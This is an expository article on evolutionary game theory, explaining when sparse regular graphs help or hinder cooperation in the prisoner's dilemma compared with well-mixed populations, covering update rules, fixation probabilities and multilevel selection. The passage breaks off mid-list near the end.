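# Sparse interaction and cooperation: when a graph helps or hinders compared with a well-mixed population

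## The prisoner's dilemma, well-mixed populations and graphs

Evolutionary game theory studies how behaviours spread through a population when the success of each behaviour depends on what others do. One of its oldest problems is cooperation, which here means accepting a loss so that someone else benefits. The standard model assumes a well-mixed population, in which every individual is equally likely to interact with every other, and cooperation dies out. Most real organisms, including people, interact repeatedly with a small number of others. The question is whether cooperation becomes easier or harder to sustain when each individual interacts with only a few fixed neighbours.

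Chen, McAvoy and Nowak (2016), in *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs*, note that structure promotes cooperation in some populations and suppresses it in others. The usual explanation for why a graph helps is that cooperators end up next to each other and share the benefits. Whether it helps depends on the payoffs, the number of neighbours, the rule by which one individual's strategy replaces another's, and whether whole groups compete as well as individuals. Even with the same network and payoffs, changing the order of births and deaths can reverse the effect.

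### The game and its payoffs

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry explains the traditional names of the four payoffs: R is the reward each player gets when both cooperate, P the punishment each gets when both defect, T the temptation payoff of a lone defector, and S the "sucker" payoff of a lone cooperator. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. A player gets a higher payoff by defecting, whatever the partner does, but two cooperators each do better than two defectors.

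A second notation shows where the payoffs come from. A cooperator incurs a cost c, and the partner receives a benefit b. If both cooperate, each also receives a synergy d, which may be positive or negative. The table gives the payoff to the player who chooses the row.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | R = b − c + d | S = −c |
| Defect | T = b | P = 0 |

Fixing P at zero loses no generality, since adding a constant to all four payoffs leaves their differences unchanged. The ranking becomes b > b − c + d > 0 > −c, which reduces to c > 0 and c − b < d < c. The upper limit on d matters because a player facing a cooperator gains c − d by defecting instead of cooperating. If d were larger than c, that gain would be negative and the game would be a stag hunt, in which cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator. Cooney (2020), in *Assortment and Reciprocity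 Mechanisms for Promotion of Cooperation*, maps out the games by the values of c and d.

When d = 0, the game is the donation game. A player then gains exactly c by defecting against any partner, and donation games differ only in the ratio b/c, apart from the units of payoff. For example, b = 2 and c = 1 give R = 1, S = −1, T = 2 and P = 0. Two cooperators earn 1 each. If one switches to defection, that player earns 2 and the other gets −1.

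### Why defectors win when everyone can meet everyone

Suppose a very large well-mixed population contains a fraction x of cooperators. Any individual meets a cooperator with probability x and a defector with probability 1 − x, so the average payoffs are

π_C(x) = xR + (1 − x)S = (b + d)x − c

π_D(x) = xT + (1 − x)P = bx

The difference π_C − π_D is dx − c. The replicator equation, the basic equation of the field, makes a strategy grow at a rate equal to its payoff advantage over the population average. For two strategies it takes the form

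dx/dt = x(1 − x)(π_C − π_D) = x(1 − x)(dx − c)

On the left, dx/dt is the rate of change of x, and on the right, d is the synergy. In a prisoner's dilemma the last bracket, d times x minus c, is always negative. If d is negative or zero, d times x is too, and subtracting c makes the result negative. If d is positive, d times x is at most d, which is smaller than c. Cooperators therefore decline from any starting point short of x = 1, and a population of cooperators collapses once a few defectors appear.

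In the example the bracket equals −1, so the odds of cooperation, x/(1 − x), shrink by a factor of e in each unit of time. A population that starts with 90 per cent cooperators is down to 50 per cent after about 2.2 units.

Making selection stronger or weaker does not stop cooperators from declining. Ohtsuki and Nowak (2006), in *The Replicator Equation on Graphs*, write an individual's fitness, meaning its tendency to reproduce, as 1 − w + w × payoff, where w is the intensity of selection. At w = 1 fitness equals payoff, and near w = 0 the game barely affects who reproduces. In the replicator equation w multiplies the whole right-hand side, so it changes only the speed of the decline. Reproduction can be cultural as well as genetic, because copying a successful neighbour's strategy has the same effect on x as a birth and a death.

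The decline leaves everyone worse off. The average payoff in the population is G(x) = (b − c)x + dx², which in the example is x, so it falls from 1 to 0 as defection spreads. *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) starts from this problem that, without some further mechanism, natural selection steadily lowers the average fitness of the population.

### Graphs and sparseness

Theorists describe who interacts with whom by placing individuals on a graph, a set of points (vertices) with lines (edges) between some of them. Two individuals joined by an edge are neighbours. An individual's degree is its number of neighbours, and a graph is regular if everyone has the same degree k. A ring is a regular graph with k = 2, and a square grid without borders is one with k = 4. The well-mixed population is the complete graph, where everyone is a neighbour of everyone else. Nowak, Tarnita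 and Antal (2010), in *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*, treat the well-mixed population as the reference point for every analysis of structure.

A graph is sparse when it has few of the edges it could have, though there is no agreed cut-off. In a regular graph of N individuals with k neighbours each, the fraction of possible edges present is k/(N − 1). For example, a hundred individuals with four neighbours each have 200 of 4,950 possible edges, or about 4 per cent. The theory depends on k being small compared with N.

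On a graph, each individual plays with all its neighbours and adds up the payoffs. In the donation game, a cooperator with i cooperating neighbours earns bi − ck, because it donates to all k neighbours, and a defector with j cooperating neighbours earns bj. Strategies usually also spread only along the graph's edges, so similar individuals cluster. This also means that a cooperator often helps the same individuals it competes with for space, which works against the cooperator.

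### Three rules by which strategies spread

The replicator equation does not specify who replaces whom, but a model on a graph must, and it does so through an update rule. *Imitation dynamics on networks with incomplete information* lists this rule among the key factors that determine how cooperation fares on networks. Three update rules recur in the literature, and a ring of six individuals can show how they differ.

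Individuals 1 to 6 are numbered around the ring, so 6 is next to 1. Individuals 1, 2 and 3 cooperate and 4, 5 and 6 defect, with b = 2 and c = 1. Individual 2 has two cooperating neighbours and earns 4 − 2 = 2. Individuals 1 and 3 have one cooperating neighbour each and earn 2 − 2 = 0. Defectors 4 and 6 each earn 2 from the cooperator beside them, and defector 5, whose neighbours both defect, earns 0. With w = 0.1, a payoff of 2 gives a fitness of 1.1 and a payoff of 0 gives 0.9.

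Under death–birth updating, a random individual dies and one of its neighbours fills the empty place, with probability proportional to its fitness. If defector 4 dies, cooperator 3 and defector 5 compete for the place. Both have fitness 0.9, so each wins half the time. If cooperator 3 dies, cooperator 2 and defector 4 compete, and each again wins half the time because both have fitness 1.1.

Under birth–death updating, one individual reproduces, with a probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a random neighbour. The boundary now moves when the offspring of 3 replaces 4, or the offspring of 4 replaces 3. Defector 4 has a fitness of 1.1, compared with 0.9 for 3.

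Under imitation updating, a randomly chosen individual either keeps its strategy or copies a neighbour's, choosing among itself and its neighbours with probability proportional to fitness. Cooperator 3 has fitness 0.9, and its neighbours, cooperator 2 and defector 4, each have 1.1, so it becomes a defector with probability 1.1/3.1. Defector 4 has fitness 1.1, and its neighbours, one cooperator and one defector, each have 0.9, so it becomes a cooperator with probability 0.9/2.9.

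Counting both ends of the cooperating stretch, the chances for a single step are as follows.

| Update rule | Cooperators gain a place | Defectors gain a place |
|---|---|---|
| Death–birth | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Birth–death | 15.0% | 18.3% |
| Imitation | 10.3% | 11.8% |

The graph, the payoffs and the arrangement are identical in all three rows. Each rule involves two random choices, one of them weighted by fitness. Ohtsuki and Nowak point out that birth–death updating applies the weighting to the first choice, while the other two rules apply it to the second. This difference determines who competes with whom. Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006) found in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs* that cooperation needs b/c > k under death–birth updating. This explains the exact tie under that rule, since b/c and k are both 2 in the ring.

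### Fixation probability and weak selection

In a finite population without mutation, chance and selection eventually leave only cooperators or only defectors, and one step from one arrangement does not determine which. The fixation probability of cooperation, ρ_C, is the chance that the descendants of a single cooperator among N − 1 defectors take over the whole population. If the game did not affect reproduction, all N individuals would have the same chance of taking over, so ρ_C would be 1/N.

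This gives two tests for whether selection favours cooperation. The first is whether ρ_C exceeds 1/N, meaning that a single cooperator is more likely to take over the population than a neutral newcomer. The second is whether ρ_C exceeds ρ_D, the chance that a single defector takes over a population of cooperators. These are separate conditions, and *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* (2026) considers thresholds for both.

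Cooperators in a finite well-mixed population fail both tests. Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2025), in *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations*, work out the payoff gap in the donation game as −(c + b/(N − 1)), whatever the current number of cooperators. The extra term b/(N − 1) is there because a cooperator cannot receive its own help, so a defector always has one more cooperator among its possible partners. A larger benefit therefore widens the gap. In their model an individual compares its payoff with that of a random other and is more likely to copy the other the better the other has done. With w for the intensity of selection, which in this model can be any positive number, the ratio of the fixation probabilities is

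ρ_C/ρ_D = exp(−w[(N − 1)c + b])

This is below 1 for every positive w. In a population of eleven, the neutral value 1/N is 9.1 per cent. With b = 2, c = 1 and w = 0.01, the probability of taking over the population is 8.6 per cent for a lone cooperator and 9.6 per cent for a lone defector. At w = 0.1 the probabilities are 4.6 and 15.4 per cent. At w = 1 the cooperator's is about four in a million and the defector's is 70 per cent.

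The conclusion does not depend on this particular copying rule. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* gives the condition for cooperation to succeed in a single well-mixed population as −(N − 1)c − b > 0. This cannot hold when b and c are positive, so no benefit-to-cost ratio is high enough. The paper notes that earlier work derived the same condition under a variety of update rules, for any strength of selection and any mutation rate.

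On a sparse graph the calculation is much harder, because the cluster of cooperators can break up into a great many shapes. Most exact results therefore assume weak selection, the limit in which w approaches zero, where the mathematics is tractable because small effects add up. Biologically, weak selection means that the game is only one of many things that affect an individual's success. A weak-selection result gives the direction of selection but little information about its strength. On a graph, w also does not simply cancel as it does in the replicator equation. Ohtsuki and Nowak expected their results to remain a good approximation for many games at higher intensities, but they did not prove this.

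### Selection inside groups and selection between them

"Strength of selection" has another meaning in this literature, and confusing it with w causes real trouble. Some models divide the population into many groups. Individuals compete inside their group, where defectors do best, and groups compete with each other, where groups with a high average payoff do best. In Cooney (2018), in *The Replicator Dynamics for Multilevel Selection in Evolutionary Games*, an individual reproduces at rate 1 + w_I × (its own payoff) and its offspring replaces a random member of the same group. A whole group copies itself at rate Λ(1 + w_G × (its average payoff)), and the copy replaces a random group. The factor Λ sets how often group events happen compared with individual ones. When groups are many and large, all of this collapses into a single number,

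λ = Λ·w_G/w_I

which is the relative strength of competition between groups.

The intensity w_I corresponds to w above and is in the denominator of λ, so weakening selection inside the groups, with everything else unchanged, makes λ larger. λ can also be high when selection is weak at both levels. For example, w_I = 0.001, w_G = 0.01 and Λ = 1 give λ = 10. Weak selection inside the groups therefore does not determine whether competition between groups is relatively weak or strong, because that also depends on w_G and Λ.

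Cooney, Levin and colleagues (2022), in *Evolutionary Dynamics Within and Among Competing Groups*, show that some cooperation can survive in the long run even when each group is well mixed, provided that λ, the relative strength of competition between groups, exceeds a threshold λ*. This threshold depends on the payoffs and on how many nearly all-cooperator groups exist at the start. To help cooperation here, a graph inside each group has to lower λ* below its well-mixed value.

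### What it means for a graph to help

Authors who report that structure helps cooperation may mean any of the following, always in comparison with a well-mixed population or well-mixed groups.

- The critical benefit-to-cost ratio is lower. This is the most common yardstick and still in current use: *Social comparison shapes the evolution of cooperation in structured populations* (2026) calculates it under weak selection for three types of network (the λ in that paper is a different quantity, which describes how individuals compare themselves with others).
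- The threshold λ* is lower, so that weaker competition between groups is enough.
- Cooperation survives for a wider range of payoffs, including games in which d is not zero and b/c alone does not describe the game.
- A simulation or an experiment shows a larger share of cooperative choices.
- The average payoff is higher.

These can disagree. Selection begins to favour cooperation at the critical ratio, but just past it, under weak selection, a cooperator's chance of taking over may be barely above 1/N. More cooperation can also lower the average payoff. With b = 3, c = 1 and d = −1.5, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but the average payoff, 2x − 1.5x², peaks at about 0.67 when two thirds of the population cooperate and drops to 0.5 when everyone does.

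Even when full cooperation would yield the highest total payoff, the cost of producing it can cancel out the gain. Han, Duong and Perc (2024), in *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare*, modelled an institution that rewards cooperators in a well-mixed population of 50, with payoffs R = 1, S = −1, T = 2 and P = 0. When each unit of reward cost the institution about 1.4 units to deliver, total payoff minus that cost was highest when only about half the population cooperated. Their model concerns incentives and has no graph, but anyone who uses the cooperation rate as a proxy for welfare faces the same problem.

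For sparse graphs, the most important conflict between measures is between the critical ratio in a single population and the threshold λ*. Cooney and colleagues found that, under death–birth updating, small neighbourhoods can make cooperation possible inside one group yet harder to sustain when groups compete. Their λ* depends on how much defectors gain in a group where nearly everyone else cooperates, and a sparse graph increases that gain when b is only slightly larger than c.

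## A regular graph when death comes before reproduction

In a well-mixed population, selection does not favour cooperation at any benefit-to-cost ratio. Ohtsuki and colleagues showed that on a large regular graph with death–birth updating, selection favours cooperation in the donation game when the benefit-to-cost ratio, b/c, exceeds the number of neighbours, k, provided selection is weak. If everyone has three neighbours, for example, a donation must give the recipient more than three times what it costs the donor.

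The derivation calculates how often neighbours share a strategy, then compares a cooperator with a defector competing for the same empty place.

### How neighbours come to resemble each other

As before, x is the fraction of cooperators in the population. q(C|C) is the probability that a given neighbour of a cooperator also cooperates, and q(C|D) is the probability that a given neighbour of a defector cooperates. In a large well-mixed population, both equal x. On a graph, offspring settle next to their parents, so q(C|C) is higher than q(C|D).

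An exact calculation would have to include the strategies of neighbours, neighbours of neighbours and so on. Pair approximation avoids this by assuming that, given the strategies of its direct neighbours, an individual's strategy does not depend on anyone further away. Counting the pairs of neighbouring cooperators is then enough.

The number of such pairs rises when a defector dies and a cooperating neighbour fills the place. The new cooperator forms one pair with its parent, plus one with each cooperator among the other k − 1 neighbours, so the average gain is 1 + (k − 1)q(C|D). The number falls when a cooperator dies and a defecting neighbour fills the place. Here the parent is a defector, so the lost pairs all involve the other k − 1 neighbours, and the average loss is (k − 1)q(C|C). Under weak selection the two events are almost equally common, and the number of pairs settles where gain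 and loss balance:

1 + (k − 1)q(C|D) = (k − 1)q(C|C)

Therefore q(C|C) − q(C|D) = 1/(k − 1). A second equation comes from counting the edges between cooperators and defectors from both ends, which has to give the same number: x[1 − q(C|C)] = (1 − x)q(C|D). Solving the two together gives

q(C|D) = (k − 2)x/(k − 1)

q(C|C) = [(k − 2)x + 1]/(k − 1)

If half the population cooperates and k = 3, a cooperator's neighbour cooperates with probability 0.75 and a defector's neighbour with probability 0.25. At k = 10 the probabilities are 0.56 and 0.44, close to the 0.5 of a well-mixed population. These values hold throughout the process because weak selection changes the fraction of cooperators, x, so slowly that neighbourhoods have time to adjust.

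The calculation requires k to be at least 3. For a ring, where k = 2, Ohtsuki and colleagues did a separate exact calculation, which is possible because one cooperator's descendants always form a single unbroken stretch. The result for a large ring is b/c > 2, so the rule holds there too.

### Who competes for the empty place

Suppose an individual dies, and one cooperating and one defecting neighbour compete for its place. Both had the dead individual as a neighbour and received the same from it, so that part of their payoffs cancels out. The cooperator has k − 1 other neighbours, but it has paid c for all k. What remains is

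cooperator: b(k − 1)q(C|C) − ck

defector: b(k − 1)q(C|D)

Since q(C|C) and q(C|D) differ by 1/(k − 1), the cooperator has on average one more cooperator among its other neighbours than the defector has. That extra neighbour provides a benefit b, so the cooperator's advantage is b − ck, which is positive when b/c > k.

Suppose k = 3, c = 1 and half the population cooperates. The cooperator has on average 1.5 cooperating neighbours and the defector 0.5, not counting the dead individual. With b = 2, the cooperator earns 0 and the defector earns 1. With b = 4, the cooperator earns 3 and the defector earns 2.

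The advantage b − ck does not contain x, so it is the same whether cooperators are rare or common. This makes the fixation probability easy to write down. For the donation game, the general formula that Ohtsuki and colleagues derived reduces to approximately

ρ_C = 1/N + w(b − ck)/2

when N is much larger than k and w is very small. If b/c > k, a lone cooperator does better than a neutral newcomer and a lone defector does worse, so cooperation passes both of the tests for whether selection favours it.

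The order of events matters because it determines which individuals compete. *Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs* (2024) states in general form that an individual under death–birth updating competes with its neighbours' neighbours. On a sparse graph, most of these are not the individuals it helps. In a well-mixed population, an individual competes with the same individuals it helps. When reproduction comes first, direct neighbours compete even on a sparse graph.

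*Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* (Allen, Lippner and colleagues, 2016) traces strategies back through random walks along the edges. If an individual picks a random neighbour, and that neighbour picks one of its own neighbours at random, the second pick is the original individual with probability 1/k. The rule requires this probability to exceed c/b. It resembles Hamilton's rule, in which helping a relative pays if b/c > 1/r, where r is the genetic relatedness of the two. Here 1/k takes the place of r, so neighbours are more closely related, in this sense, when each individual has fewer of them.

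### The same result as a changed payoff matrix

Ohtsuki and Nowak restated the result in a form that covers other games as well. Under weak selection and pair approximation, a game on a regular graph follows the replicator equation of a well-mixed population with a different payoff matrix. The payoffs R and P stay as they are. S rises by some amount m and T falls by the same amount. For death–birth updating, *Replicator equation on networks with degree regular communities* (2018) gives the shift as

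m = [(k + 1)R + S − T − (k + 1)P]/[(k + 1)(k − 2)]

R and P carry the weight k + 1 because individuals on a graph mostly meet their own kind. The term S − T is there because whatever a cooperator gives to a defector also strengthens a competitor. In the donation game the shift becomes

m = [kb − (k + 2)c]/[(k + 1)(k − 2)]

At k = 3 this is (3b − 5c)/4. With c = 1, that gives 0.25 for b = 2 and 1.75 for b = 4.

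| Payoff | b = 2, well-mixed | b = 2, k = 3 | b = 4, well-mixed | b = 4, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R (both cooperate) | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| S (lone cooperator) | −1 | −0.75 | −1 | 0.75 |
| T (lone defector) | 2 | 1.75 | 4 | 2.25 |
| P (both defect) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With b = 2 the changed game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but a milder one. With b = 4 it is no longer a dilemma, because cooperating gives a higher payoff than defecting against both a cooperator (3 versus 2.25) and a defector (0.75 versus 0). In general the cooperators' advantage is m − c, which is positive exactly when b/c > k. As k grows, m shrinks to zero and the game approaches the well-mixed one.

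Individuals on the graph still receive the original payoffs, so a lone defector gets b from a cooperating neighbour. Cooney and colleagues stress that the new payoff matrix describes how fast cooperators and defectors reproduce relative to each other, and should not be used to calculate how well a group is doing. This distinction becomes important once groups compete.

The matrix form also shows what happens when the synergy d is not zero. At k = 3 the cooperators' advantage is

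3(b − 3c)/4 + d(1 + x)

which now depends on x. Take b = 4, c = 1 and d = −0.5. Cooperators have the advantage while they are in the minority and lose it above one half, so the two strategies coexist at 50 per cent. Now take b = 2, c = 1 and d = 0.5. Here cooperators spread if they already make up more than half the population and die out otherwise. Both games are prisoner's dilemmas, and in a well-mixed population both end in defection. Ohtsuki and Nowak found the same two patterns in their own examples at k = 3, one with a stable mixture at 1/2 and the other with a tipping point at 5/7.

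With synergy, the two tests for whether selection favours cooperation also come apart. Putting these payoffs into the fixation formulas of Ohtsuki and colleagues gives, for large N:

- ρ_C > 1/N if b + (k + 1)²d/(3k) > ck
- ρ_C > ρ_D if b + (k + 1)d/2 > ck

For b = 2, c = 1, d = 0.5 and k = 3, the left side of the first condition is 2.89, which is less than the required 3. The left side of the second condition is exactly 3, equal to its right side. A lone cooperator is therefore less likely to take over than a neutral newcomer, but as likely as a lone defector.

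### Simulations

Ohtsuki and colleagues tested the rule by placing a single cooperator at a random position among defectors and running the process until one strategy had disappeared. They repeated this a million times for each setting, with w = 0.01, populations of 100 and 500, and degrees from 2 to 10. The regular graphs were of three types:

- rings, on which each individual interacts with its k/2 nearest neighbours on either side
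- triangular, hexagonal and square lattices, the square ones with either four or eight neighbours
- random regular graphs, which have random edges but give everyone exactly k neighbours.

They also ran two types of network with unequal degrees, using the average degree for k.

Agreement was good, but cooperation always needed a ratio somewhat above k, so b/c > k was necessary but not quite sufficient. The gap was smaller with 500 individuals than with 100, and largest on the unequal networks with an average degree of 10.

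Two of the assumptions behind the rule could be responsible. Pair approximation is exact only on an infinite tree, which has no loops, while lattices have many short ones. The derivation also assumes that N is much larger than k, which is doubtful for 100 individuals with ten neighbours each. A later proof settled which assumption is responsible for regular graphs.

### The exact threshold in a finite population

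Chen (2011), in *Sharp benefit-to-cost rules for the evolution of cooperation on regular graphs*, proved the rule without pair approximation. For any regular graph with N individuals, and cooperators that start in random positions, weak selection favours cooperation if

(b/k − c)(N − 2) + b(2/k − 2) > 0

Collecting the terms in b turns this into b(N/k − 2) > c(N − 2). As long as N is greater than 2k, both sides can be divided by N/k − 2, and the critical ratio is

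(b/c)* = (N − 2)/(N/k − 2)

Zeng, Feng and Szolnoki (2025) state the threshold in this second form in *Evolutionary Dynamics with Self-Interaction Learning in Networked Systems*. For a random regular graph with N = 50 and k = 4, this form gives 48/10.5 = 4.571. *Social comparison shapes the evolution of cooperation in structured populations* reports the same baseline, calculated by a different route.

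| Neighbours k | Critical b/c, N = 100 | Critical b/c, N = 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.04 | 2.01 |
| 4 | 4.26 | 4.05 |
| 10 | 12.25 | 10.38 |
| 25 | 49.0 | 27.7 |
| 60 | none | 78.6 |

The formula has no term for loops, so a lattice and a random regular graph with the same N and k have exactly the same threshold. The gap in the simulations on regular graphs therefore comes from population size. With 100 individuals and k = 10, the simple rule underestimates the threshold by more than two units.

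Solving the formula for N shows that cooperation requires a population larger than 2k(b − c)/(b − ck). With k = 4, that means more than 32 individuals when b/c = 5 and more than 248 when b/c = 4.1. In very small populations, the critical ratio can be far from the one given by the simple rule. In the ring of six individuals used earlier to compare update rules, b/c = 2 gave an exact tie for a stretch of three cooperators. The critical ratio over the whole process is 4, however, because a lone cooperator or a pair has a disadvantage that a stretch of three does not.

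These results assume that cooperators start in random positions. Chen and colleagues showed that on a finite regular graph the critical ratio depends on where the cooperators start, and gave a way to calculate it for any arrangement. Richter (2019), in *Evolution of Cooperation for Multiple Mutant Configurations on All Regular Graphs*, used their method to check every regular graph with 6 to 14 individuals and at least three neighbours each. For ten individuals with three neighbours each, random placement requires b/c > 6, but on the best graph, with five cooperators clustered together, Richter's result translates into a ratio of about 3.3. The best sparse graphs consist of tight blocks joined by only one or two individuals, so defectors have few routes into each block. As N grows, these differences fade and the critical ratio comes to depend only on k.

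The other assumption is weak selection. Allen and colleagues compared exact weak-selection thresholds with simulations on several networks of 100 individuals, in which cooperating reduced fitness by 2.5 per cent, and found the thresholds highly accurate. This comparison does not cover games that largely determine an individual's success.

### Why a dense graph favours spite

With N = 100 and k = 60, N/k − 2 is −1/3, and the formula gives a critical ratio of −294. The condition holds only if the benefit b is negative and large enough. An individual therefore has an advantage if it gives up 1 unit of payoff to harm each neighbour by more than 294 units, a behaviour biologists call spite.

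The exact condition of Allen and colleagues shows where the sign change comes from. It compares a cooperator with a random individual two steps away, its typical competitor. Let t₁, t₂ and t₃ be the expected times during which two individuals one, two or three random steps apart have different strategies. Cooperation has the advantage if

b(t₃ − t₁) > ct₂

The cooperator receives help from individuals one step away, while its competitor receives help from individuals three steps away from the cooperator. The bracket measures how much more help the cooperator gets than its competitor. On a regular graph, t₁ = N − 1, t₂ = N − 2 and t₃ = N − 3 + N/k, and these values reproduce the threshold above. The term N/k appears because a random walk returns to its start after two steps with probability 1/k.

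When N is less than 2k, t₃ is smaller than t₁, and the competitor gets more of the cooperators' help than the cooperator does. On a dense graph, the competitor is usually also the cooperator's neighbour, so it gets help from the cooperator, which cannot help itself. At exactly N = 2k, the two effects cancel, and selection favours neither helping nor harming at any benefit-to-cost ratio.

On the complete graph, the extreme case, the payoff gap between cooperators and defectors was −(c + b/(N − 1)). Replacing the benefit b with a harm h changes the gap to h/(N − 1) − c, which is positive when h is more than N − 1 times the cost. In a population of 100, the harm must be more than 99 times the cost, which few real behaviours could achieve. In a group of five, it only has to be more than four times the cost. So the main effect of a dense graph in a large population is to rule out cooperation,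 and spite is a realistic outcome only in small groups.

What counts as dense depends on how evenly individuals divide their attention. Allen and colleagues also worked out cases in which everyone has one close partner, with an edge of weight v, and k other neighbours with edges of weight 1. An individual interacts with the partner v times as often, and is v times as likely to pass its strategy on there. In a large population the critical ratio is

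(v + k)²/(v² + k)

With nine ordinary neighbours and v = 1, this is 10, as the usual rule gives for ten neighbours. With v = 9 it drops to 3.6, although everyone still has ten neighbours. Even a complete graph can support cooperation if the partner's weight is high enough. For N = 100, the weight must exceed 12, and at a weight of 50 the critical ratio is about 9.9. Judging only by how many contacts someone has can therefore make cooperation seem much harder than it is.

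### What recent models change

The rule stays the same under some changes to the model. *Predicting success of cooperators across arbitrary heterogeneous environmental landscapes* (2026) studies a ring where rich and poor sites alternate, so the benefit depends on the site. To first order in w, the rule is the same as on a uniform ring.

The threshold can be lower when the game changes with the players' behaviour. *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* studies a case where two neighbours who both cooperate next play a game with benefit b₁. After any other outcome, their next game has a smaller benefit b₂. The paper approximates this with a single fixed game in which mutual cooperation gives each player b₁ − c and a lone defector gets b₂. This is a donation game with benefit b₂ and a synergy of b₁ − b₂, so the two conditions for games with synergy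 apply. On a large graph with k = 4 and c = 1, a difference of 0.5 between the benefits lowers the required b₁ from 4 to 3.46 for ρ_C > 1/N and to 3.25 for ρ_C > ρ_D.

The paper also reports that changing games can rescue cooperation on a complete graph if b₁ − b₂ is more than about three times the cost c. But with a synergy greater than c, the game is effectively a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In the snowdrift game, where cooperating is the best reply to a defector, the same kind of change has the opposite effect and raises the threshold.

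In *Social comparison shapes the evolution of cooperation in structured populations*, an individual's fitness depends on its own payoff plus s times the average payoff of its neighbours. A positive s means that having successful neighbours makes an individual more successful, and a negative s means that it suffers from their success. For a large regular graph without triangles, the paper's formula simplifies to

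(b/c)* = (k + s)/(1 + s)

for s above −1. At k = 4 the critical ratio is 3 for s = 0.5 and 7 for s = −0.5. This makes sense, because with a positive s, some of the benefit a cooperator hands out comes back as fitness. The authors also searched for the mix of individual values of s that makes cooperation easiest. On a random regular graph of 50, they got the threshold down to zero, but with an average s of about 50. Individuals would have to weigh their neighbours' payoffs far more heavily than their own, and the authors acknowledge that they have not calibrated these values against behavioural data.

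Zeng and colleagues let individuals interact with themselves. Each has a loop of weight ℓ back to itself, in addition to k ordinary edges of weight 1, and the critical ratio becomes

(b/c)* = [N(k² + 3kℓ + 2ℓ²) − 2(k + ℓ)²]/[N(kℓ + k + 2ℓ²) − 2(k + ℓ)²]

When the loop weight ℓ is 0, this formula reduces to the earlier one. For N = 100, raising ℓ from 0 to 1 lowers the critical ratio from 4.26 to 3.11 at k = 4, and from 12.25 to 6.62 at k = 10. At k = 60, no ratio is high enough without a loop, but cooperation becomes possible when ℓ is above about 0.21, and the critical ratio is about 78 at ℓ = 1. At k = 2, a weak loop makes cooperation slightly harder.

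The loop lets an individual keep its strategy, but it also lets a cooperator play the game with itself, bearing the cost c and receiving the benefit b. A cooperator that keeps part of its own benefit is less of an altruist, and as ℓ grows the critical ratio approaches 1, where cooperation is favored whenever b exceeds c. The paper presents this as the effect of people sticking to their own strategy, but sticking to a strategy does not help by itself. Under imitation updating, where individuals can also keep their strategy but earn nothing from themselves, the threshold on a large graph is higher, at k + 2.

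## The same graph when reproduction comes before death

Ohtsuki and colleagues found that if reproduction comes first (birth–death updating) in the same donation game on the same graph, selection never favours cooperation, whatever the benefit-to-cost ratio, just as in a well-mixed population. Under imitation updating, selection favours cooperation only if b/c > k + 2. With four neighbours and c = 1, a benefit of 5 is enough under death–birth updating but too small under imitation updating.

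Both results rest on the same assumptions as b/c > k: weak selection, pair approximation and a population much larger than k.

### What the change does to the payoffs

In the changed payoff matrix, the update rule affects only m, the amount added to S and taken from T. *Replicator equation on networks with degree regular communities* gives these shifts:

birth–death: m = (R + S − T − P)/(k − 2)

imitation: m = [(k + 3)R + 3S − 3T − (k + 3)P]/[(k + 3)(k − 2)]

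In the donation game, R + S − T − P is (b − c) − c − b − 0, which equals −2c. The birth–death shift is therefore

m = −2c/(k − 2)

A later equation in the same paper has −c/(k − 2) here, which does not follow from the paper's own formula, but the sign and the conclusion are the same. The shift does not depend on the benefit b and is negative, so the lone cooperator's payoff falls and the lone defector's rises. The shift is −2c at k = 3, −c at k = 4 and −c/4 at k = 10. With b = 4, c = 1 and k = 3, S goes from −1 to −3 and T from 4 to 6. Under death–birth updating, the same graph turned this game into one where cooperating gave a higher payoff.

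For imitation updating, the shift in the donation game is m = [kb − (k + 6)c]/[(k + 3)(k − 2)]. Subtracting c gives the cooperators' advantage, k[b − (k + 2)c]/[(k + 3)(k − 2)], which is positive when b/c > k + 2. The table shows this advantage, m − c, for b = 6 and c = 1. In a well-mixed population it is −1.

| Neighbours k | Death–birth | Imitation | Birth–death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.25 | 0.50 | −3.00 |
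| 4 | 0.80 | 0 | −2.00 |
| 10 | −0.45 | −0.58 | −1.25 |

The signs in this table show whether cooperation spreads or declines, but the sizes do not show how fast. Ohtsuki and Nowak left out a factor that only affects speed, which for birth–death updating is w(k − 2)²/(k − 1). With this factor restored, the cooperators' disadvantage is wck(k − 2)/(k − 1), compared with wck in a well-mixed population where everyone plays k random partners. At k = 3, cooperators on the graph decline half as fast as in the well-mixed population, even though their disadvantage appears three times as large in the table. The graph slows the decline because a cooperator's offspring often replaces another cooperator, leaving the number of cooperators unchanged.

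In every prisoner's dilemma, R is less than T and S is less than P, so R + S − T − P is negative and the birth–death shift works against cooperators, even with synergy. Cooney and colleagues found that the shift also raises the threshold λ* when groups compete.

### Who competes with whom

*Evolutionary stability on graphs* (Ohtsuki and Nowak, 2008) offers a simple picture that lets us count the payoffs by hand. When cooperators are rare, they settle into clusters in which a cooperator has on average one cooperator among its neighbours, not counting one neighbour whose strategy is already known. We can therefore picture a line of cooperators surrounded by defectors, and ask whether the tip of the line is more likely to advance or retreat.

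When k = 3, b = 4 and c = 1, the cooperator at the tip has one cooperating neighbour, so it earns 4 − 3 = 1. The cooperator behind it has two and earns 8 − 3 = 5. A defector next to the tip earns 4, and defectors further out earn nothing.

Under birth–death updating, the line advances when the tip's offspring replaces a defector beside it, and retreats when that defector's offspring replaces the tip. The tip's payoff is 1 and the defector's is 4. Raising b to 400 changes these payoffs to 397 and 400. The gap is always ck, because the tip receives b from the cooperator behind it but also gives b to the defector it competes with.

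Under death–birth updating, there are two cases:

- If a defector next to the tip dies, the tip competes for the empty place with defectors further out. The payoffs are 1 and 0, because the tip's help went to the individual that died.
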